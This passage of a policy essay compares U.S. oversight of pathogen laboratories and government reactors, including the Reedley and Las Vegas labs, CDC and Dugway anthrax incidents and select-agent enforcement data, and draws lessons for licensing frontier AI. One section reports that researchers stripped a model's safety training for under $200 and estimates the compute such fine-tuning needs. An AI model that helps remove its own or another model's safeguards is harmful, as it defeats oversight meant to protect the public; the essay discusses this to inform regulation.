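On 31 January 2026 police and the FBI began searching two houses in Las Vegas, one of them owned by a company connected to Zhu. *Chinese Biolab Investigation* (2026), a set of slides by Nevada's counter-terrorism centre (SNCTC), describes an attempt to open a laboratory in the city. Someone moved materials there from California and, in late 2023, took them to a short-term rental house.

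The link to Reedley is therefore well supported, but calling the house a "biolab" is harder to justify. The FBI tested 15 of the 1,266 samples it collected, just over 1%. KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab* reports that most of the items looked like components of test kits, and that the influenza samples were old and not engineered. KNPR (2026) adds that many other samples had degraded too far to identify. These findings fit a store of leftovers better than a working laboratory. However, the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Exposure to property linked to Las Vegas bio lab probe* (2026) quotes a police report that people who entered the garage became "deathly ill", and the published results do not explain why.

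KTNV reported in May that prosecutors had dropped the federal charges against the property manager, leaving a local charge of improper waste disposal. The Nevada officials list a lack of "clear authority to regulate or investigate" among their main lessons.

### What federal law leaves out

Several federal rules cover parts of a private laboratory's work. Employers must protect staff from infected blood, importers of infectious material need a CDC permit, and laboratories that test patient samples need certification. But no federal agency licenses a laboratory just for keeping dangerous microbes. The four biosafety levels come from a government guidance manual, which a laboratory usually has to follow only if it holds a select agent or takes federal money.

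The committee quotes a January 2023 finding by GAO, Congress's audit agency, that the United States does not oversee privately funded research on pathogens outside the select-agent list, even if the work could make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous. The Scientist notes that in Britain, a central body must approve a new high-containment laboratory.

No one counts these laboratories either. In 2007 GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies and found that none was responsible for tracking the number of level 3 and level 4 laboratories. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) called for a national strategy. The number had been growing since the 1990s, and faster after the anthrax letters of 2001, but no single agency had assessed how many the country needed. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) found that there were more of them and that still nobody knew the total. CIDRAP News'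 *GAO report reiterates biolab oversight gaps* (2013) reported that the country also still lacked national standards for building and maintaining them.

The available counts measure different things:

| Count | Number | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 laboratories, 2007 (GAO) | 15, at least one of them only planned | Level 3 |
| Level 3 laboratories registered for select agents, 2008 (GAO) | 1,362 | Laboratories with no select agents |
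| Institutions registered for level 3 work, 2024 (FSAP) | 181 | Institutions with no select agents |
| Institutions registered for level 4 work, 2024 (FSAP) | 8 | Institutions with no select agents |

The figures of 1,362 and 181 are not directly comparable, because one university can have many separate laboratories. Only 16 of the 181 institutions are commercial, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Companies also need level 3 rooms for some unlisted microbes, so the true number of companies with such rooms is almost certainly higher, though nobody knows by how much.

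### Vials that their owners had forgotten

Even holders of listed agents sometimes fail to register, usually because they do not know what they have. In its January 2024 proposed rule, USDA reported that institutions had notified the programme at least 100 times since 2003 after discovering that they held select agents for which they were not registered. Some of these institutions were registered for other agents. Often a scientist had left and nobody had taken over the samples. Some vials had obsolete names on them, and laboratories had stopped using others decades before the rules existed.

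The 100 cases come to about five a year, and they include only material that someone found and reported to the government. People have a reason not to report, because unregistered possession can bring civil or criminal penalties. Someone who finds an old vial can quietly destroy it instead.

The proposal would have written into the regulations a duty to report such discoveries immediately, and created a form for doing so. It is unclear whether that duty became final in December 2024, when APHIS, which runs USDA's side of the programme, completed the changes to the list (APHIS, 2024). A promise not to punish prompt reports would probably reveal more old samples than the duty would. An AI regulator should consider making the same promise to developers that discover, after training, that a model has accidentally crossed a threshold.

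### Orders and bills since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to write, within 180 days, a strategy for governing and tracking dangerous gain-of-function research that receives no federal money. The office was also to propose legislation where the government lacked the power to do this. The research policy of July 2026 does not yet cover privately funded work.

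In Congress, Costa and David Valadao, a Republican from a neighbouring district, have backed a bill, which KMJ (2026) dates to 2025, to strengthen federal oversight of high-containment laboratories. They were still asking colleagues to pass it after Zhu's conviction (*Costa, Valadao Call for Passage of Public Health Lab Safety Legislation*, Rep. Jim Costa's office, 2026). Overseeing only high-containment laboratories would be a poor fit for the Reedley case, which inspired the bill, because the warehouse had hardly any containment. Some cities have acted without waiting for Congress, including Fresno, whose council took a first vote on its own laboratory ordinance in August 2023.

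### AI developers outside a licence

For AI, the largest gap would probably be models that anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December the best of these, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October the research group Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

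Epoch's estimate is the better guide to danger because Raschka used general benchmark scores, which are a weaker measure of whether a model can break into a computer network. Both estimates leave out the stronger models that American companies keep in-house, so the distance to the real frontier is greater than either one.

If these gaps persist, a licence that kept a dangerous closed model from the public might gain three to seven months before somebody published a similar one for download. Hospitals and software companies could use that time to fix the flaws such a model can find. But the licence would not stop the second model. A Chinese developer has little reason to apply to the Commerce Department, and if American websites had to remove the files, foreign ones could still host them.

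People who modify downloaded models are harder still to find. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues described removing the safety training from one of Meta's models for less than $200. The formula from the previous section shows why this is so cheap. Suppose that a model uses 50 billion weights at a time and someone trains it further on 100 million tokens:

6 × (5×10^10) × 10^8 = 3×10^19 operations

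That is less than a millionth of the 10^26 threshold. One Nvidia H100 chip could do that much computation in about 21 hours, and eight could do it in under three. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $42.

Small American developers below the threshold would be easier to find, but nobody would be looking for them. This would also distort the regulator's view of its own success. The select-agent programme's record of no deaths covers only the laboratories it regulates. An AI regulator that counted incidents only among its licensees could likewise report good results while incidents occurred at unlicensed developers.

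A developer that rents computers is less visible because it needs no building of its own. Renting also lets foreign companies use chips they may not be allowed to buy. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on rented servers with Nvidia chips.

### Asking suppliers to report customers

Hidden laboratories and hidden AI developers both have to buy materials and equipment. The CDC found that American laboratories had supplied many of the pathogens at Reedley, and the committee complained that nothing required those laboratories to check who Zhu was. It proposed requiring photo identification from buyers of dangerous pathogens and of equipment that could make them deadlier, as is already required for cold medicines that contain an ingredient of methamphetamine.

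An older case shows both the value and the weakness of relying on suppliers. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria from a supplier in Maryland, using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. The supplier shipped them, and its staff became suspicious and alerted the CDC only when Harris telephoned to ask why the delivery was taking so long. Possessing plague was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud, as they later did with Zhu. The case helped persuade Congress to pass the 1996 law on transfers.

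Companies that make DNA to order have a harder task, because they have to recognise dangerous sequences as well as suspicious customers. Many screen their orders voluntarily. To test this screening, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and reported in 2024 that 36 had sent the fragments. A buyer can also split an order among suppliers so that none sees enough of the sequence to become suspicious. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory.

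Cloud companies, which rent out computers, would have an easier job than DNA suppliers in one respect. A training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, so no cloud company would overlook the order. The Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who were training large models that could help hackers, but the Biden administration left office without finishing the rule.

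Such a reporting duty should cover American customers too, since a domestic developer can also stay hidden. Reports should go to a single office that adds up each customer's use across suppliers, which would catch anyone who splits a training run between two clouds. Chip sellers would also have to report, because a developer with its own data centre doesn't need to rent from a cloud. Resale, smuggling and foreign clouds would still leave gaps.

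Supplier reports would do almost nothing about people who modify downloaded models. A $42 job looks like any other, and a duty to report all such jobs would send the regulator more records of students and small businesses than it could review. The last good opportunity to control these models comes before the original developer publishes the weights. If that developer is abroad, the United States would need an agreement with that developer's government, or better defences against whatever the model can do.

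### A register of everyone

The other remedy is to make everyone register, whatever they hold. A national list of all level 3 and level 4 laboratories would answer the question GAO has been asking since 2007. A few hundred or even a few thousand institutions could fill in a short form each year without much trouble.

Zhu would not have registered, since his companies had not even registered with California as producers of medical waste. A register would still have helped in Reedley if it had covered stores of infectious material as well as purpose-built laboratories. Failing to register would have been an offence in itself, so Harper would have had an agency to call, and prosecutors could have charged Zhu over the pathogens.

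A universal register of AI developers would be much less useful. Hugging Face hosted more than two million models by late 2025, many of them slight variations on others, and a list of everyone who had trained or altered one would barely help officials decide where to look. They would do better to register large computing sites, compare that list with the suppliers' reports, and inspect any unregistered site whose operator had bought, say, 20,000 chips for it.

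Of the two remedies, supplier reporting should come first, because it does not depend on the honesty of the person the regulator is trying to find. Whoever receives the reports also needs the authority to follow them up, including by entering an unregistered site and testing the models there. Each federal agency that heard about Reedley at first looked for the things on its own list. The city could not get a single vial tested, even though it had a warehouse full of samples and was willing to pay for the tests.

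## Government laboratories and reactors that regulate themselves

Regulators did not know about the laboratory in Reedley. The government does know about its own laboratories and reactors, but the agency that runs them is often the one that checks them. The CDC helps run the select-agent programme and also keeps select agents itself. The Energy Department authorises reactors that the NRC does not license. AI licensing would face the same problem, because the military already uses frontier models and could train its own.

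### The CDC's anthrax samples

On 5 June 2014 a scientist at a CDC bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with chemicals to kill them, so that colleagues could test a faster way of identifying them. Staff checked for growth after 24 hours, although the procedure they had borrowed called for 48. They saw none and moved the samples to rooms with weaker containment. On 13 June a scientist noticed bacteria growing on one of the test plates. The laboratory had meant to sterilise the plates a week earlier, but somebody could not open the steriliser's door. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on “Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident”* (2014) quotes the CDC's admission that it would never have discovered the mistake if the door had opened.

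The committee put the number of staff potentially exposed at 84. In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, the CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, said the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81. Nobody fell ill, and the samples that left the laboratory were probably dead, since they had spent much longer in the chemicals than the sample that grew. The CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax* mainly blames the lack of a written study plan approved by senior staff. The scientists had also used a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have worked, and they did not know the published research well enough to see that their method might leave some spores alive.

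Inspectors from the Agriculture Department arrived on 23 June and found anthrax in unlocked refrigerators in a corridor that staff walked through freely. They had to track down some missing containers themselves. According to *Testimony of Dr. Jere Dick* (2014), people without approval could enter potentially contaminated rooms for at least four days after the discovery. The department ordered two CDC laboratories to stop all work with select agents.

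The same bioterrorism laboratory had sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006. The CDC responded with a transfer policy, but staff did not apply it in 2014. The health department's inspector general criticised CDC laboratories in 2008, 2009 and 2010, and reported in 2011 that the select-agent programme's inspectors had missed violations at federal laboratories. In March 2014, less than three months before the incident, Agriculture Department inspectors found inaccurate inventories and gaps in the decontamination plan during a visit. The inspector general had also identified the central weakness in a 2010 audit, after another CDC laboratory shipped live botulism bacteria in 2006. The audit found that the CDC's biosafety plan did not require scientists to confirm that select agents were dead before transferring them. Frieden conceded that the CDC had dealt with earlier incidents one at a time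 and had not fixed the broader pattern.

### Twelve years of live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, killed anthrax with radiation and supplied it to laboratories developing detectors and other defences. On 22 May 2015 a private company told the CDC that it had found live spores in a shipment. Dugway had certified 86 batches as dead since 2004. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), staff retested the 33 batches that remained and found live spores in 17. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) counted 575 live shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. The concentrations were low and nobody fell ill, but 31 people took preventive treatment.

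The Army concluded that no single person or failure was directly responsible. Scientists knew too little about how much radiation the spores could survive, or whether damaged spores could recover. The investigators also described a culture of complacency going back to at least 2008, in which leaders played down accidents and some staff manipulated the documents used to certify batches as dead.

This verdict seems generous. At a hearing in July 2015, published as the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016), a CDC official said that Dugway's own tests had repeatedly found growth after irradiation. Staff had simply irradiated those batches again. The official thought they should have realised their margin of safety was too small. Dugway had better evidence than anyone else that the science was uncertain.

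Inspectors visited only every two or three years. The Army found that laboratories prepared extensively for announced inspections and tended to cut back their work with select agents while inspectors were there. The inspectors looked at buildings and written procedures, but did not review how Dugway produced its anthrax. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Biological Safety and Security Implementation* (2016) found that military laboratories had received irregular inspections or none at all, and that the department did not require anyone to check that corrected faults stayed corrected.

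Dugway had also broken the rules before. In 2007 it shipped live anthrax after ignoring a test that showed the bacteria were alive, and in 2010 it shipped more botulinum toxin than an unregulated package may contain. By 2015 the health department's inspector general had imposed 20 fines worth $2.4 million under the select-agent rules, but had responded to Dugway's violations with letters. A lawyer from that office told the committee that fining a federal laboratory only moves money around within the government. A fine would still have cut the budget of Dugway's commanders. Congress took this view of hazardous waste in 1992, when it let states fine federal facilities.

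Suspension worked better. In August 2015 the Army's investigators found contamination outside the primary containment at Dugway and told the CDC, which suspended the site's registration for anthrax and, three days later, for every select agent. The CDC also suspended the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in 2019. A civilian agency could stop a military laboratory because the law requires the military to register like everyone else. The Defense Department was slower to fix its own problems. By March 2018 it had carried out 18 of the Army's 35 recommendations and, according to GAO, had no way to measure whether they were working.

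### The CDC and the Agriculture Department inspect each other

CDC inspectors who shut down a CDC laboratory embarrass their own agency. To reduce this conflict of interest, the CDC moved its part of the select-agent programme in 2003 to an office that had no registered laboratories, and in October 2012 it agreed that the Agriculture Department would lead inspections of CDC laboratories. The department had led 11 of these inspections by July 2014.

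The Agriculture Department's harsh report on the anthrax incident suggests that it did not protect the CDC. Still, the two agencies run one programme, and each has laboratories that the other inspects, so both have a reason to be lenient. In a 2017 report, GAO found that CDC inspectors were still taking part in inspections of CDC laboratories because of their expertise in human diseases. In March 2015 the agencies agreed that the CDC would lead inspections of the Agriculture Department's laboratories, but the department itself led at least three later that year. Its officials said they had overlooked the change.

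The programme's enforcement record is better evidence that the conflict of interest matters. GAO reported in 2016 that the programme had referred other laboratories for possible penalties after they failed to kill a pathogen completely, but had not referred two such incidents from 2014 at its own parent department. The programme may have had good reasons in each case, but an independent regulator would not have had to persuade anyone of that.

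GAO judged the programme against five requirements: structural independence, the ability to carry out reviews, technical expertise, transparency, and the authority to enforce rules. It found shortcomings in all five. Programme officials and many laboratories defended the existing structure, mainly because inspectors could ask CDC scientists for help with unfamiliar equipment. In Britain, a separate health and safety agency oversees such laboratories.

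The programme has since carried out all 11 of the report's recommendations, according to GAO. A joint procedure adopted in December 2017 has each agency check, before and after an inspection, that the right agency is in charge. An outside review in March 2019 made eight more recommendations, and the programme said that an independent board would regularly assess the risks of its structure. These changes make it harder to overlook the rule about who inspects whom, but they did not separate the regulator from the laboratories. The two agencies still jointly ran the Federal Select Agent Program in 2024.

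### Why the Energy Department regulates itself

When Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, it left most of the government's own nuclear sites outside the NRC's authority. The Energy Department now owns these sites, hires contractors to run them, and writes and enforces most of their nuclear safety rules. For decades secrecy hid the results from the public. In June 1989 FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. Its contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

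In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as an outside check on the Department of Energy. The Board examines the Department's defence sites and sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publicly accept or reject them. It cannot order changes or close a site. In 2009 it warned that an earthquake and fire at the Los Alamos plutonium building could expose people outside the site to more than 100 times the dose in the Department's guideline. The Department accepted the recommendation and strengthened the building, but in 2022 it dropped a plan to upgrade the ventilation to its highest safety grade. If the NRC had licensed the building, it could have made that upgrade a condition of the licence.

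The Board also depends on the Department for information. In 2018 the Department issued an order that restricted the Board's access to facilities, staff and documents. Congress responded the following year by strengthening the Board's legal right of access.

The Department came close to accepting an outside regulator in the 1990s. In 1996 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that it would seek to transfer regulation of its nuclear safety to the NRC. The two agencies then ran a trial at a laboratory in Berkeley, a radiochemical plant at Oak Ridge and a storage pool for used fuel at Savannah River. NRC staff concluded that they could regulate the sites without great expense or major changes to the buildings. The Department's leaders disagreed, worrying about the cost of bringing older sites up to NRC standards and about whether the Department or its contractors would hold the licences.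 By 1999 a new secretary, Bill Richardson, had decided that the benefits did not justify the trouble, and Congress never passed the law needed for the transfer.

The trial was probably too easy to settle the matter, since it included no plant that made weapons parts. But the organisation that would have lost power also decided whether the trial had succeeded.

### Five reactors in the summer of 2026

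In May 2025 President Trump told the Energy Department to authorise new reactors from private companies. According to Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026), his order set a goal of at least three test reactors reaching criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The administration treats these projects as research under the Department's control, so they do not need an NRC licence.

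Antares reached criticality first, at Idaho National Laboratory on 4 June. Valar Atomics followed in Utah on 18 June. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear developers race for Trump goal of 'criticality' before July 4 deadline* describes Valar's reactor as the first the Department of Energy had authorised outside a national laboratory. Deployable Energy was third, at the end of June, and Aalo Atomics started its reactor early on 4 July. Oklo became the fifth when it started a test reactor in Texas on 5 August, according to the Department's *Office of Nuclear Energy Celebrates Fifth Advanced Reactor Criticality* (2026). In 2022, the NRC had turned down an application from Oklo for a different reactor.

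The companies beat the target, but it was technically modest. Antares and Valar ran their reactors at "zero power", which produces almost no heat. Fuel that has hardly run cannot melt after a shutdown the way the core at Three Mile Island did. The low danger is a good argument for a quick review, but it also means that the tests provide little evidence about how a full-size plant would behave in an accident. The Department of Energy (2026) nevertheless announced that the Antares test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely".

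The Department of Energy's own staff reviewed the companies' safety documents and their readiness to start the reactors. The Department reports that seventeen of the reviewers for the first four reactors came from the office that cleans up old nuclear sites. In January 2026 the broadcaster NPR reported that the Department had cut hundreds of pages from its safety and security orders for these reactors and had shared the new versions with the companies but not the public. The Safety Board covers only defence sites, so it does not oversee these reactors either.

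The Department of Energy chose the companies, worked to the president's deadline and decided whether each reactor was safe enough to start. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who sat on Oklo's board until taking office in 2025, celebrated in July, saying the president had asked for three reactors and the Department had "delivered four". The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission was in much the same position in 1956, when his agency was both promoting the Fermi 1 reactor and judging its safety.

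These tests could also influence NRC licensing. The Washington Examiner's *First reactor in Trump pilot program hits milestone* reports that the administration hopes the programme will be a fast route to commercial licences, and since October the NRC has let applicants cite data from such reactors. Using that data is sensible for measurements of the chain reaction, but the NRC will still need evidence about cooling and emergency systems from reactors that have run at high temperatures.

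### Secrecy, urgency and the Navy's record

The NRC already licenses two private factories that make fuel for the Navy from highly enriched uranium, and its inspectors hold the necessary clearances. This weakens one of the arguments government agencies make for regulating themselves, that outsiders would learn secrets. Their argument that a regulator could delay urgent work is stronger, since a bioterrorism laboratory might have to test a suspicious powder overnight. But a law can make exceptions for emergencies and still cover the laboratory's other work.

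The argument from expertise is harder to answer, because few people outside the government know how to run a weapons plant. The usual example is the Navy's reactors, which no regulator licenses. The Navy has operated them for more than 7,000 reactor-years and reports no reactor accidents. Design, training and operation are controlled by an admiral, who serves an eight-year term, far longer than most political appointees. The programme has used mostly similar pressurised-water reactors since the 1950s, and the officers in charge live within metres of them.

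Other military programmes regulated themselves with worse results. In 1961 a small Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators. The Soviet navy had several fatal reactor accidents. Even in the US Navy's programme, sailors at a training site in South Carolina cheated on qualification exams for years without being caught, and in 2014 the Navy expelled at least 34 sailors. The Navy's success therefore seems to come from its discipline, long-serving leaders and familiar technology more than from self-regulation. It also accepts some outside scrutiny from the NRC, which has reviewed its new reactor designs as an adviser.

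| Sites | Outside safety check | Can the outsider stop work? |
|---|---|---|
| CDC laboratories | Agriculture Department, the CDC's partner | Yes |
| Military laboratories with select agents | CDC and Agriculture Department | Yes |
| Energy Department defence sites | Safety Board | No |
| Test reactors authorised since 2025 | No licensing by the NRC | No |
| Naval reactors | NRC advice on new designs | No |

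An agency that built frontier AI would have few of the Navy's advantages. The technology changes within months, the best engineers work for companies, and no official has spent eight years running such a programme.

### Models that the government builds or buys

AI laws have mostly left the government's own models unregulated. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from the catastrophic risks that developers must assess.

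The bills in Congress are written for companies. The heavier duties in the July text of the FRONTIER Act depend partly on revenue, so they probably would not apply to an intelligence agency that trained its own model with appropriated funds, however much it spent. The MONITOR Act's approval rule would not apply to a model that an agency kept on a classified network. The draft SAFE AI Act would cover internal use, but it would put its evaluators inside companies.

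A model that the Pentagon buys is different, because the company that trained it would still owe the duties of a large developer. Oversight would weaken if the military later adapted the model on its own computers. The company's evaluator might lack clearance to see the new version, and the commerce secretary could halt its use only by giving an order to another Cabinet department.

A government that is also a major customer has a second conflict of interest. It may go easy on a supplier it depends on, or use a licence to win better terms. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over such terms. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. On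 25 September 2026 an appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

A customer may reasonably refuse to buy a product that its maker can alter or restrict. The designation went further than a refusal to buy, but Anthropic could still develop models and sell them to the public. If the company had needed a federal licence to train its next model, the administration could have threatened its whole business over a disagreement about one contract. A different department would issue the licence, but its head would answer to the same president. Congress could reduce this danger by forbidding the regulator to consider whether a developer sells to the government, or on what terms, and by letting the developer sue if the regulator does so.

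For models that agencies train or modify, the select-agent programme is a better example than the Safety Board. Military laboratories must register with a civilian regulator, and in 2015 that regulator stopped all of Dugway's work with select agents. An AI law could likewise require agencies to register their most capable models and admit evaluators with security clearances. The president could still overrule a suspension in an emergency, but only by a written order sent to the intelligence committees in Congress.

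## Peach Bottom and Fort Detrick: how often regulators shut a licensee down

The CDC's suspension of Dugway in 2015 was unusual. Inspectors usually respond to faults by telling the licensee to correct them, and most reactors and registered laboratories never receive an order to stop. Three cases show what led regulators to give that order, and the yearly statistics show how rare it is.

### Asleep in the control room

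On 24 March 1987 the NRC received a tip that operators were sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom, a plant with two working reactors in southern Pennsylvania. Its investigators concluded that operators and supervisors had at times slept or otherwise neglected their duties for at least five months, particularly on the night shift. The NRC's resident inspectors at the plant had not caught this.

A week after the tip, the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down the one reactor that was running and to keep the other, already closed for refuelling, out of service. The Atomic Energy Act allows the NRC to suspend a licence, and the NRC's rules let such an order take effect before any hearing if safety requires it. The company could restart only after the NRC accepted a plan for fixing the problem.

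That took two years, because the problems went well beyond a few tired operators. In January 1988 the president of INPO, the industry's own inspection body, told the company that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. One reactor restarted in April 1989 and the other late that year.

The NRC fined the company $1.25 million and fined individual operators. The company later paid about $130 million to settle claims by the plant's other owners, who had lost two years of cheap electricity. The shutdown cost far more than the fine, as it did at Davis-Besse, where the fine was under 1% of the cost of the outage.

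### An infection that Texas A&M did not report

In February 2006 a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis after helping to clean a chamber used to expose mice to airborne *Brucella*, which was then a select agent. The university should have told the CDC immediately. CDC inspectors made a routine visit 13 days after the exposure and did not find out about it.

The university kept quiet about the infection for more than a year. Edward Hammond, who ran a small watchdog group called the Sunshine Project, uncovered it in April 2007 by requesting records under Texas law. The CDC then ordered the university to stop its *Brucella* work. Hammond next obtained records suggesting that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. On 30 June the CDC used its power under the select-agent regulations to suspend all of the university's research on those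 agents. When inspectors returned in July, they found that vials were missing and that people were working without approval.

The suspension lasted about a year, and Texas A&M had to satisfy the CDC that it had corrected the violations. In February 2008 the university also agreed to pay $1 million, an unusually large sum for this programme. By 2015 the CDC had referred 68 cases to the health department's inspector general, who had found violations in 30 of them, according to the encyclopedia article *Select Agent Program*. The 20 resulting fines, excluding Texas A&M's, averaged about $74,000.

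### The Army's wastewater

The Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, works on Ebola and other Tier 1 agents. A flood in May 2018 damaged the steam plant that sterilised its wastewater, so the institute switched to chemical treatment. In June 2019 CDC inspectors found that the new system was unreliable, that staff were not following some safety procedures, and that some staff lacked the required refresher training.

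In July 2019 the CDC ordered the Army institute at Fort Detrick to stop its work with dangerous pathogens and suspended its registration, under the same regulations it had used against Texas A&M. It let some studies resume in November and restored the full registration in March 2020, about eight months after suspending it. The Army said no pathogen had escaped from the laboratories.

Of these three problems, the regulator's inspectors found only the one at Fort Detrick. At Dugway, a private company found the live anthrax. In 2016 the Federal Select Agent Program suspended a commercial laboratory after another federal agency reported that the laboratory had been transferring a toxin without permission. These cases may overstate how often outsiders find problems first, since a scandal that a regulator missed attracts more attention. Routine inspections also lead to suspensions. In February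 2021, a month after an inspection, USDA suspended a laboratory for violating seven sections of the rules, in a letter that the group Judicial Watch later obtained (*Suspension of Registration*, 2022).

Even so, an AI regulator would need ways for employees, customers and competitors to report what inspectors miss. A hotline alone may not be enough. The two inspectors general who oversee the select-agent rules run confidential reporting systems, but the Federal Select Agent Program has counted no more than five reports in any year since 2015. Hammond succeeded because a state law gave him access to the university's records, and no such law covers a private AI company's internal records.

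### Select-agent sanctions since 2015

According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, an institution under full suspension must stop all use of select agents but may keep them in secure storage. If the danger is narrower, officials can send an "immediate action" letter that halts one activity, one scientist's work or the use of one room. An institution with many lesser faults has 30 days to fix them, or can volunteer for a corrective action plan with a longer timetable. Revocation is for institutions that are unwilling or unable to comply.

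The programme has published annual figures since 2015:

| Year | Registered institutions | Inspections | New suspensions | New corrective plans | Matters passed to the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 291 | 216 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 2016 | 276 | 181 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| 2017 | 263 | 169 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| 2018 | 253 | 206 | 5, all partial | 1 | 9 |
| 2019 | 247 | 189 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 2020 | 244 | 149 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
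| 2021 | 233 | 206 | 2 | 0 or 3 | 22 |
| 2022 | 234 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| 2023 | 226 | 197 | 0, but 1 revocation | 0 | 16 |
| 2024 | 230 | 196 | 0 | 1 | 14 |

The Federal Select Agent Program reported one suspension for 2019, presumably Fort Detrick's. The programme's publications are inconsistent about corrective plans in 2021.

Of the 273 reports of releases in 2024, 190 came from unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that discover a select agent in a patient's sample. Institutions also reported nine losses, most of which turned out to be record-keeping mistakes. The 14 matters that went to the FBI included all nine losses, a trespasser and a suspicious email. The programme revoked no registrations that year and referred one institution for a possible fine.

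### What a year without suspensions can prove

Suppose that every registered institution has the same chance, p, of being suspended in a given year, and that one suspension does not make another more likely. The chance that none of 230 institutions is suspended is then

(1 − p)^230

The probability of a year with no suspensions falls to 5% when p, the true annual suspension rate, is about 3/230, or 1.3%. The record for 2024 is therefore compatible with any true rate from zero to about 1.3%. At the upper end of that range, the programme would suspend three laboratories in an average year, so the 2024 record alone cannot show whether it has stopped suspending them.

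The three years from 2022 to 2024 are more informative. The programme imposed three suspensions in 690 institution-years of registration, a rate of 0.43%. From 2015 to 2019 it imposed 14 in 1,330, a rate of 1.05%. So the rate almost certainly fell. This assumes that suspensions are independent, which is not quite right because a new director or policy can affect every case at once, but such a change would itself be a reason for the fall.

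Fewer inspections cannot explain it, because the Federal Select Agent Program carried out almost as many from 2020 to 2024 (945) as from 2015 to 2019 (961). Many of the later ones were less thorough, though. During the pandemic, the programme did 103 of its 149 inspections in 2020 remotely, and only 19 of its 206 inspections in 2021 entirely on site.

### Compliance, quiet pressure or reluctance

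The programme says this is because laboratories follow the rules. Its 2024 report cites the small number of compliance problems, but this is weak evidence because a lenient inspector would also record few. The accident figures are better evidence. In 2016 registered institutions reported 78 possible exposures, involving 194 workers. In 2024 they gave 69 people medical checks or treatment after releases. The two reports count slightly different things, and both rely on laboratories to report their own accidents, but the drop from 194 people to 69 is large enough to suggest some real improvement.

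Officials may also get results without suspending anyone. The Federal Select Agent Program (2016) acknowledged that people often see a corrective plan as an alternative to suspension. But these plans became rarer, when they should have become more common if they were replacing suspensions. Weak laboratories may instead have left the programme. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions withdrew, far more than were suspended. Most said they no longer needed select agents, but a laboratory facing expensive repairs might give the same reason. Immediate action letters may also have replaced some partial suspensions, but the Federal Select Agent Program reported only two immediate action observations for 2025, too few to account for much of the drop in partial suspensions.

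The last possible explanation is that officials hesitate to use a drastic power. In a suspension letter released along with the 2021 one, USDA (2022) describes a laboratory that kept misreporting its inventory, although its responsible official had given a written assurance after each incident that staff had been retrained. The regulator had evidently accepted that assurance more than once. In *Division of Select Agents and Toxins*, an internal review, CDC staff called their enforcement options "limited and difficult". Reluctance was probably part of the explanation then, but it would not by itself explain why suspensions later became rarer.

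The programme could largely settle why suspensions have fallen by publishing how many serious violations its inspectors find each year and what happened after each one. It already grades violations as low, moderate or serious. If serious findings fell along with suspensions, better compliance would be the likely cause, but if they stayed level, the programme would have become more lenient. Both counts would still miss some violations. GAO, for example, could not establish how many times laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely between 2003 and 2015. An AI regulator should publish such figures from its first year, because outsiders will otherwise be unable to tell whether shutdowns are rare because companies are safe or because the regulator is lenient.

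### The NRC's small fines and rare orders

The NRC punishes licensees far more often. In a typical recent year it has taken roughly 50 to 100 "escalated" actions, its term for responses to more serious violations. Most concern hospitals, industrial radiographers and other users of radioactive materials. Perhaps one or two dozen a year include a fine. In 2020 the NRC proposed fining the Tennessee Valley Authority about $900,000 over the restart of a reactor at Watts Bar and inaccurate statements about it. The Authority is federally owned, so a regulator evidently can fine a federal body, though the select-agent programme had never done so by 2015.

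The NRC rarely uses its strongest measures. Only a few plants have been in Column 4 of its action matrix, including Pilgrim and the two reactors at Arkansas Nuclear One in the 2010s. No plant has been in Column 5, where it would have to stop running. Peach Bottom appears to be the last operating power reactor that the NRC shut down by formal order. NRC staff drafted another shutdown order for Davis-Besse in 2001, but the agency never issued it.

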